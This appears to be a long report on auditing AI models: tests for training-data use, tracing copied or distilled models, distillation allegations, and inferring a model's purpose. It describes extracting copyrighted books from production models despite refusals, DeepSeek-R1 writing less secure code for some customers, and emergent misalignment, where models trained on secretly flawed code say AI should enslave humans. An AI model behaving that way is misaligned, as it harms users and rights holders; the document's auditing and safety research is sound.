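Another kind of watermark is a slight preference for certain words throughout a text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text so that green words are a little more common than usual. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the auditor can detect it by counting green words in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which this worked with only 5% of the training text watermarked. But 5% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 300 billion tokens, far more than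 any publisher owns, so the method is better suited to small fine-tuning sets.

### Extracting long passages

Extraction means getting a model to output long passages of its training data. It needs no preparation, and it is strong evidence because a long passage could have continued in so many other ways. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough bound:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

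Suppose each of the next 50 tokens could be either of two equally plausible words. There are then 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about a million billion. An auditor who tries 1,000 prompts has roughly a one in a trillion chance of getting the right one by luck. This figure is only approximate because real continuations aren't equally likely, and it doesn't hold if the text is predictable, like number sequences and boilerplate, or if the prompt gives the answer away.

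Researchers usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Those working with very long outputs require a longer match, because long outputs are more likely to contain short matches by coincidence.

A match shows that the model learned the wording, but not always that the developer had a complete copy. Liu and colleagues found that their models could complete passages even after every exact copy had been removed from the data. They also fine-tuned models on short fragments of a passage, and these models could complete it even though no long stretch of it appeared in the data. Somebody must have the passage to cut it into fragments, so the wording still comes from the original.

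Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has a 0.5% probability of producing all 50, so even a 1% probability is strong evidence that the model has memorized the passage.

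The table shows how much of two novels the models could reproduce this way. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
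| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues could get Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. *Sandman Slim*, whose author was a plaintiff in a suit against Meta, is more typical. For most of the 200 books they tested, the model could reproduce less than 2% of the text, even counting passages it had as little as a 0.1% chance of generating. So an auditor who can't extract a book learns almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

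Positive results are much more reliable. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% minimum. In one of these novels, the most probable passage had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model trained on a book because it can complete passages that the book quotes from other sources. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These parts included the book's quotations from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which appear all over the web. Before testing a passage, an auditor should search for it online and discard it if it appears outside the book.

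A model that has memorised a whole book may have learned it from a different copy than the one the auditor has in mind. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of *1984*, but not the editor's foreword or the appendix in the Books3 edition. This suggests the model learned the novel largely from other copies.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models only a short opening from each book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the same *Harry Potter* book:

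| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more thorough attempt recovered more of its memorised text. Its 4.0% still comes to about 3,200 words.

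*Harry Potter* was again unusual. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most runs produced 10% or less of the text. As expected, none of the models could begin reproducing a novel published in July 2025, after their training. They also all failed on *The Duchess War*, an older novel that is in Books3.

For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events but reproduced no passage long enough to count as extracted text. A model could learn the characters and events from summaries and fan sites.

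If a model reproduces several thousand consecutive words of a book, that is very strong evidence that its developer trained on a copy of at least that part, though courts have differed on the legal significance of reproduced text. The words don't show whether the copy came from Books3, another pirate library or a scanned paperback. To identify the copy, an auditor should look for something that only one copy contains, such as a misprint, a scanning error or a planted trap.

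### Filling in surprising words

A model may have learned a text even if it can't recite it or refuses to. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model supplies one word at a time.

1. A small language model reads the text and finds words that are hard to guess from the context. One example is "hexagon" in a sentence that tells somebody "you're basically a hexagon".
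2. The auditor can also ask other small models to guess these words, and drop any that they get right.
3. The auditor hides each remaining word in turn and asks the model under audit to fill it in.
4. If the model gets at least two right, the auditor counts the text as memorised.

GPT-4 was tested on excerpts from novels, about half of which were presumed to be in its training data. When the hidden words were characters' names, the test caught 75% of the presumed members and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. Of the excerpts it flagged, 82% were presumed members. Asking GPT-4 to continue each excerpt and measuring the overlap with the original gave a ratio of only about 1.3.

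These rates are uncertain because the excerpts came from BookMIA, in which simple word counts can separate the two groups of books. The presumed members were also popular books, whose characters appear in many reviews. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may affect their results.

They also tested 100 articles that the New York Times had listed in its suit as memorised by GPT-4. By May 2024, OpenAI's models no longer reproduced the articles word for word, but the probe still flagged 44 of the 100 with GPT-4, compared with 24 of 100 CNN articles published after the model's cutoff. With GPT-3.5, it flagged 23 and 20, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

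The effect was much clearer when Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a set of test questions, so they knew it had seen them. The share of surprising words it filled in correctly rose from 17% to 90%. However, direct fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than seeing a text once during pretraining.

The probe shares features with both extraction and membership inference. As with extraction, a judge can read and assess its answers without statistics, but a single word is far easier to guess than a long passage. As with a membership test, it has no guaranteed false positive rate. An owner can fix that by choosing the surprising word at random before publication, which makes the word a canary.

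### Choosing a method

| Method | Access | Preparation | Strength of a positive result | Meaning of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary with a rank test | Token probabilities for chosen strings | A random string added before collection, with the alternatives kept private | The false positive rate is at most *k*/*N* | Little if the string appeared only a few times |
| Watermark or copyright trap | Usually token probabilities; text alone for invented facts and green words | A mark repeated many times, ideally across many documents | The same bound if the mark was a random choice; otherwise uncertain | Some, if open models trained on similar data reveal the mark; deduplication may have removed it |
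| Extraction | Text | None | Very strong for long, unusual passages; weak for quotations and boilerplate | Almost nothing, since models memorise few books and may refuse to recite them |
| Surprising words | Text | None | Modest, with likelihood ratios of about 2 to 5 for GPT-4 | Little, especially for small models |

A newspaper could use extraction to investigate whether a developer used its archive, and put canaries in its new articles. A canary added in 2026 can show that the developer collected the new articles, but not that the developer had used the archive before then.

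## Tracing a model to the model it came from

In May 2024 three students in the United States announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it matched OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost only $500 to train. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, which explained some of the resemblance, but not why Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts in an ancient script from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). TechNode reports that the Chinese team had spent months scanning the slips and labelling the characters by hand, and had not published the results. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the team, as saying that the two models even made the same errors.

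Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared successes. A question usually has one right answer, which any competent model may give, but many possible wrong ones. Two models can still share errors without one copying the other if both developers trained on the same mislabelled public data. Here the labels were unpublished, which made that explanation very unlikely.

The blogger Java Tech Enthusiast, in *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, summarises a test on 1,000 images of slips. Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 images that both got wrong. If the errors had been independent, we would expect an overlap of about 46 (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). Some of the excess could be because certain characters are hard to read. However, the models gave identical answers on 87% of the images and were both right on only 752, so they must have given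 the same wrong answer on about 118. These figures are second-hand, but they fit what the Chinese team said.

Llama3-V's code was also nearly identical to MiniCPM's apart from renamed variables, and its tokenizer included special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. When users renamed the variables in MiniCPM's weights to match, the weights ran in Llama3-V's code. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* describes the differences between the two sets of weights as resembling random noise with an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. One would expect such differences if somebody had copied the weights and changed them slightly, and separate training would be very unlikely to produce them.

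The students first said that their work came before MiniCPM's and that they had reused only a tokenizer. They then acknowledged that the architecture was "very similar" and took the model down. Two of them, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, apologised for not checking that the work was original and said that the third, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. According to Yicai Global, the two had asked Aljadery for the training code and received no answer. Nobody produced a record of independent training, though the students' statements don't amount to an admission that someone copied the weights.

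### A trace of the training order

Most cases involve no private training data, like the collection of bamboo slips, that could identify a copied model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the order of the original model's training data. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a trace of this pattern remains when someone copies a model and trains it further. The name comes from palimpsests, parchments on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer text.

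Developers normally shuffle their data before training. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original's randomised training run. If so, the suspect's probabilities can't be related to the original's shuffle, even if the suspect's developer trained on the same texts in another order. Because the shuffle is random, a test for such a relationship has a known false positive rate, as does a test that uses a randomly chosen canary.

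The test has four steps.

1. The original's developer draws a random sample of training examples and notes when the model saw each one.
2. The tester obtains the probability that the suspect model gives to each example.
3. The tester compares this with the probability from an independent reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. The tester calculates whether examples that came later in training tend to have higher adjusted probabilities.

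The test statistic is

φ = ρ(log *p*_suspect(*x*ᵢ) − log *p*_reference(*x*ᵢ), *t*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the position of example *x*ᵢ in the training order, and ρ is the rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated orders and 1 for identical ones.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a large sample of *n* examples, a correlation of ρ is about ρ√*n* standard errors from zero. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero, and one at least that large would arise by chance 16% of the time. With a million examples, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, which is too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

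Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia, using 100,000 examples of 64 tokens each. For 25 of them, the *p*-value was 10⁻⁸ or less. The other four were among the smallest models tested, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from. With one to five million examples, all 12 models tested from the OLMo family had *p*-values below 10⁻⁴. Six models trained independently of the Pythia training orders all had *p*-values of at least 0.1.

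The test also suggested that pythia-2.8b-deduped was mislabelled. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Its probabilities had no detectable relationship to the order of that data (*p* = 0.91), but they were strongly related to the order of the full Pile (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers had been using the model to study how training works, apparently while mistaken about its training data.

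Further training weakens the trace slowly. After another 544 billion tokens of training, one OLMo model still gave a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁰ when tested against the order of its first pass through the data. A later version, after 2.3 trillion more tokens, gave a *p*-value below 10⁻⁴, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

A simpler approach is to compare two models' outputs, but independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than related models do. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier similarity test to pythia-1.4b. The model's outputs matched those of an independently trained Pythia model 79.8% of the time, but matched those of its own fine-tuned descendant only 77.1% of the time. The test would have wrongly identified the independent pair as related, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁵.

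The training-order test can also mislead if two developers train on the same data in the same order. In the table of Pythia results, separately trained models of different sizes all correlate with one order, which their developers reused. If a developer publishes its data already shuffled, a rival's model could match because it was trained on that data in the published order, without being derived from the developer's model.

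### Access to the suspect model

If the suspect's service returns only text, the tester can estimate a probability by giving the model the start of an example and checking whether its next token matches the example's. In a trial with three million examples, one answer per example gave a *p*-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a test of this general size, with access to token probabilities, would cost about $179 on GPT-4.1 mini.

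Tracing is harder when it starts from text the suspect has already published, such as the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two methods. The first counts short sequences of words that occur in both the suspect text and the training data, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median *p*-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model was trained further, for 43% of the original training length, even 19.2 million tokens gave no clear result.

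The second method needs far less text but much more computation. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in different orders. If the suspect text came from the original model, that model should predict it better than the retrained copies. With very small models that wrote children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a *p*-value below 0.001. For an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers compared three existing versions that differed only in the order of the final data. The median *p*-value with 640 tokens was 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 0.06. With the small models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original pretraining used.

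An outside auditor can use these tests only if they know the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Some developers of open models publish this order. Other developers can run the tests themselves, or release the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that someone else can check the result.

All the experiments used models that inherited weights. A distilled model learns from another model's text instead, and that text carries only a faint trace of the original's training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether the trace remains after distillation, so a negative result would not rule out distillation.

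### Characteristic wording

Auditors looking for distillation often start with the suspected model's style. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* compares how often several models used certain expressions in the same test scenarios. The Chinese models compared were Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Model | Prefaces such as "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | Em dashes |
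|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 56% | 95% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12% | 28% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2, told that it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 93% |

Kimi K3 had sometimes called itself Claude, but it used the "with you" prefaces about an eighth as often as Claude did, and its punctuation was closer to GPT-5.2's. When told that it was Claude, GLM moved towards Claude's wording but exaggerated it, writing "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude. GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude, possibly from Claude's answers or from other people's imitations of them. Because the markers were chosen by hand, the table is more useful for suggesting where a model might have come from than for testing whether it did.

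A classifier can make the comparison more systematic. The auditor collects answers to the same questions from several known models, trains a classifier to tell the models apart, and runs it on the suspect's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe existing methods for detecting machine-written text as inexact and often unreliable, and most of those methods only try to distinguish models from people. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will also assign an unfamiliar model's text to whichever listed model is closest. Even an accurate match in style doesn't show how the suspect acquired that style. The auditor should at least test the classifier on models known not to have been trained on the alleged source, to see how often it wrongly matches them to that source.

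### Models that use another model's name

Many models give the wrong name when asked who they are. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* put 32 questions and greetings to 102 models, repeating some of the prompts. More than a third of the models claimed to be a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39% of the time. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one question by calling itself ChatGPT and another by saying that DeepSeek had developed it.

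A model can call itself ChatGPT without having been distilled from it. People post their conversations with chatbots on the web, and developers collect those pages for pretraining. A base model learns from them that a helpful assistant, when asked its name, often answers "ChatGPT". If post-training doesn't teach the model its own name firmly enough, it may give the most familiar one. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that OLMo 3's pretraining corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, and that the 32-billion-parameter base model called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers before any instruction tuning.

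The same study fine-tuned this base model on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing any that mentioned a model or AI company. The model called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on answers written by people, and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. The study's explanation is that the model had already learned from the web to associate Claude's writing style with its name, so learning to imitate the style also made it more likely to use the name.

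The researchers checked this by having another model rewrite Claude's answers in the style of a caveman. Training on the rewritten answers produced almost none of the effect in two of the three models tested, though in DeepSeek-V3.1 almost half of it remained. Each experiment was run only once, with 22 questions about identity, so small differences mean little. But the main result makes identity claims hard to interpret in either direction, because a small amount of tuning can create them and further tuning can remove them. Developers can also easily replace "Claude" with another name in a training set before using it.

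A model's claims to be another model may also disappear at any time. On 17 July 2026, four of Kimi K3's ten answers to a direct question identified it as Claude. Three days later, all ten answers gave its own name, and the researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed the service. An auditor who relies on such answers should save them with the date, the exact prompt and any system instructions.

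### Subliminal learning

A model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences containing only numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on those sequences, and it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

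The two models have to share a starting point, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and tuning changes the first model, the teacher, by a small amount Δ. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs change with each weight. If the second model, the student, takes a small step to reduce this difference (measured as squared error), its weights change by

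η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the size of the step. This change points at least partly in the same direction as Δ, because their dot product is η‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, including the changes behind the love of owls. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different too, and there is no such guarantee. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally failed when the two models had different bases.

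Subliminal learning could help establish a model's lineage. If fine-tuning a suspect model on another model's number sequences gives it one of the other model's unrelated traits, the two may share a base model. The auditor would need permission to fine-tune the suspect model, and would first have to try the test on models whose lineage is known.

The Claude names in the OLMo experiment have a different cause. They appeared in models that do not share a base model with Claude, and mostly depended on a recognisable writing style. Not every trait passed from teacher to student. A Qwen model tuned on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40% of the time, but it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Claude hedged every time.

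### The distillation allegations

OpenAI has complained publicly about unauthorised distillation since early 2025. Around that time, users noticed that DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT. The allegations became much more detailed in 2026. Most of the published evidence now comes from the accusers' account records, not from the suspect models' outputs.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, information attached to the requests and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that industry partners had corroborated some of the findings. The information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also said that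 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), extends the accusations to seven Chinese companies. It gives these counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
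| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

According to the report, the other two used less direct methods. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect users' conversations with them.

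In July, the US government also claimed that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's model to develop Kimi K3 (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

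When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported an earlier version of the accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the company had not answered a request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry has defended the companies. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to depend on them. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice.

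The argument from timing is weak if a company can redirect its requests to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. The point about American companies has some support. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's habits even if Thinking Machines never used Claude.

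Account logs are much better evidence than outputs of who collected the answers. By themselves, they can't prove that a company trained on those answers or establish how much its model improved as a result. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has not published records that would let an outsider check. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and cites distillation as a reason for tighter export controls on chips. The volume alone makes some use in training plausible. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, more than three times the post-training data of Olmo 3.

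In the September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did the same with some requests. If so, an auditor who sends questions to such a service may be testing Claude, which would explain why the answers resemble Claude's. Where the weights are public, the auditor should run the model independently and compare its answers with the service's.

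A developer could watermark its model's answers by making the model slightly favour certain "green" words. This could provide evidence that another model was trained on those answers, because a set of distilled answers may come almost entirely from one model. A match would show that the suspect model had learned from watermarked answers. The developer would still need the account logs to tell whether the company behind the suspect model had collected the answers itself or bought them from someone else.

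## Inferring what a model was built for

An auditor may know which model a developer started from and what data the developer trained it on, and still not know what the resulting model was built to do. People also use "purpose" to mean four different things.

- The declared purpose is what the provider says the product is for. The company advertises its program for recording audiobooks.
- The design purpose is what the developer trained and tuned the model to do. The engineers tuned this one to copy any voice from a ten-second recording, and kept the version that fooled listeners most often.
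- Foreseeable use is what a sensible observer would expect people to do with the model, whether or not the developer wants it. Some people will imitate a victim's relatives on the phone.
- Actual use is what customers do. Most of them may be making birthday messages.

Advertisements and documentation are evidence of a model's declared purpose, and usage records are evidence of its actual use. A capability profile is mainly evidence of the design purpose, and inferring even that takes several steps. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of some of these terms.

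### From an uneven ability to a purpose

Inferring a model's use from its uneven abilities requires three assumptions: that the unevenness comes from an emphasis in training, that the developer chose that emphasis to produce the stronger ability, and that people use the model for that ability.

The first link can fail because of chance, contamination, an outside tool or transfer from another skill. The second link can fail even when the auditor is right about the data. OpenAI put a selected collection of chess games into GPT-4's training data, but it didn't build GPT-4 to be a chess program. Developers also use some data because it is plentiful or cheap. The third link depends on customers, whom the auditor can't study by testing the model.

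Each step in the inference adds doubt. An auditor might be 90% sure that a strength comes from training emphasis. If it does, they might be 70% sure that the developer wanted the ability, and if so, 60% sure that customers mostly use the model for it. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. Separate evidence for one of the steps, such as a job advertisement or a sales brochure, often helps more than further testing.

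### DeepNude

All three links held for DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reports that, in tests, the program put female anatomy on a picture of a man. The anonymous developer told Vice that the program was trained on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women.

An auditor could have inferred this from the man's picture alone. Such a mistake would be rare in a model trained on both sexes but almost unavoidable in one trained only on women. The inference was also easier than it would be for a general model, because DeepNude had only one task. Knowing that it used pix2pix would not have helped an auditor identify its purpose, because pix2pix is a public technique for converting one kind of image into another. The developer got the idea for DeepNude from networks that turn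 daytime photographs into night-time ones.

The program's other uneven abilities were harder to interpret. It worked best on swimsuit photographs, and The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) reports that it failed on full-length dresses. The training data may have contained few such dresses, or the task may be harder when clothes cover more of the body.

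The program's purpose was already obvious from its interface. The website showed a sample result, and the program did nothing except remove clothing from pictures. Testing it on a man's picture also revealed that the developer had trained it only on women, but not why. The developer said that nude images of women are easier to find online, and that a male version might follow. A shortage of male images would explain the program's failure on men, but it wouldn't tell us why anyone built the program.

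People used the program for what it was designed to do because it had no other function. Even so, no test of the program could show whether the women in customers' photographs had consented. The developer gave curiosity, fun and money as motives, but also told Vice about having wondered whether the program could hurt someone, so harmful use was foreseeable.

### Claude's strengths in coding and security

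The evidence of purpose is weaker for the second component in Epoch AI's benchmark scores. This component favours agentic tasks, and Claude models ranked highest on it. That profile matches Anthropic's known priorities, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the company produced it deliberately.

However, that interpretation came after the analysis. The analyst first described the component as strength in agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague then said it was Claude. A match found this way may be luck, like a large residual picked out from 40 tasks, because AI companies have many known priorities that a random pattern could resemble. Epoch later found that newer Claude models are also above their general level in software. This is better support, because by then there was a definite pattern to look for. Before looking at the scores, an auditor should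 write down the suspected purpose and the tasks on which it should show.

Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, has a much more striking strength in computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

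According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because an exploit can require many correct steps in a row. If an exploit takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36%. An auditor who saw these results might therefore mistake a moderate general improvement for training to attack software.

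Outside tests confirm the improvement. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier frontier models, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which gathered about fifteen security benchmarks, calls it a major advance in developing exploits. But these tests can't confirm where the skill came from. The only evidence for that is the word of the developer, which has an interest in not seeming to have built a weapon. The word "explicitly" also leaves room for a lot of relevant training, because training a model intensively to find and repair bugs will teach it much of what an attacker needs to know.

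Carlini and colleagues accept that the same improvements help the model both patch flaws and exploit them, so the skill is poor evidence of how people will use the model. Anthropic first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers for defensive work. It could also foresee attacks, whatever it had trained the model to do, because it had measured the skill and discussed in the same announcement how attackers might benefit.

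### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A weakness can also seem to show what a model was built for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran every combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results. Another language model graded the code, and its accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91% on 85 responses that a person also graded.

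With no description added, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model. R1's rate rose to 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Press reports of CrowdStrike's tests two months earlier gave somewhat different figures. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a normal rate of about 23%. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives 42.1% for projects linked to the Islamic State, and a refusal rate of 61%.

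Chance may explain part of the Tibet result. One description accounts for 250 responses. If the normal rate also comes from 250, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and we would expect about three differences that large by chance among 120 such comparisons. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't explain how it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

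The grading method also matters. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes an informal, unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect that used a separate yes-or-no rule for each task. About 85% of the code was insecure even without any sensitive words, according to a commenter who looked at the data, so the rate had little room to rise.

If the effect is real, there are several possible causes:

- DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code for certain groups. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely.
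- The effect is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to comply might learn to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and then behave badly when it meets them. This is the explanation CrowdStrike finds plausible.
- The association comes from ordinary pretraining data. The high figure for the Islamic State fits this, since text from almost any country describes that group with hostility.
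- The model is close to refusing and produces a poorer answer when it doesn't.

FDD (2025), an American think tank, said the findings highlighted threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models. An eight-point rise in the error rate can't support that conclusion about purpose. Someone who wanted to sabotage particular customers would also have little reason to do it so unreliably.

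Researchers can test some of the explanations because DeepSeek has published R1's base model as well as R1. If the base model shows the same effect, political post-training can't be the main cause. DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training a version of Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that this model often had even stronger biases than R1. Testing that version of Llama without DeepSeek's training would help show whether the biases came from R1's answers.

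The refusals are much better evidence of design. In its written reasoning, R1 sometimes called Falun Gong a sensitive group and planned the code in detail, but then gave a stock refusal. A model is unlikely to learn that sequence unless its developer trained it to refuse certain subjects. But DeepSeek may have meant to restrict political discussion, not programming help.

### Emergent misalignment

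CrowdStrike's preferred explanation relies on a real phenomenon, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. When they fine-tuned the more capable GPT-4.1 the same way, the rate was about 50%.

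In their comparisons, this change did not appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Since the insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, the difference must come from what the answers implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples of an assistant secretly harming its users learns to act like a harmful assistant in general.

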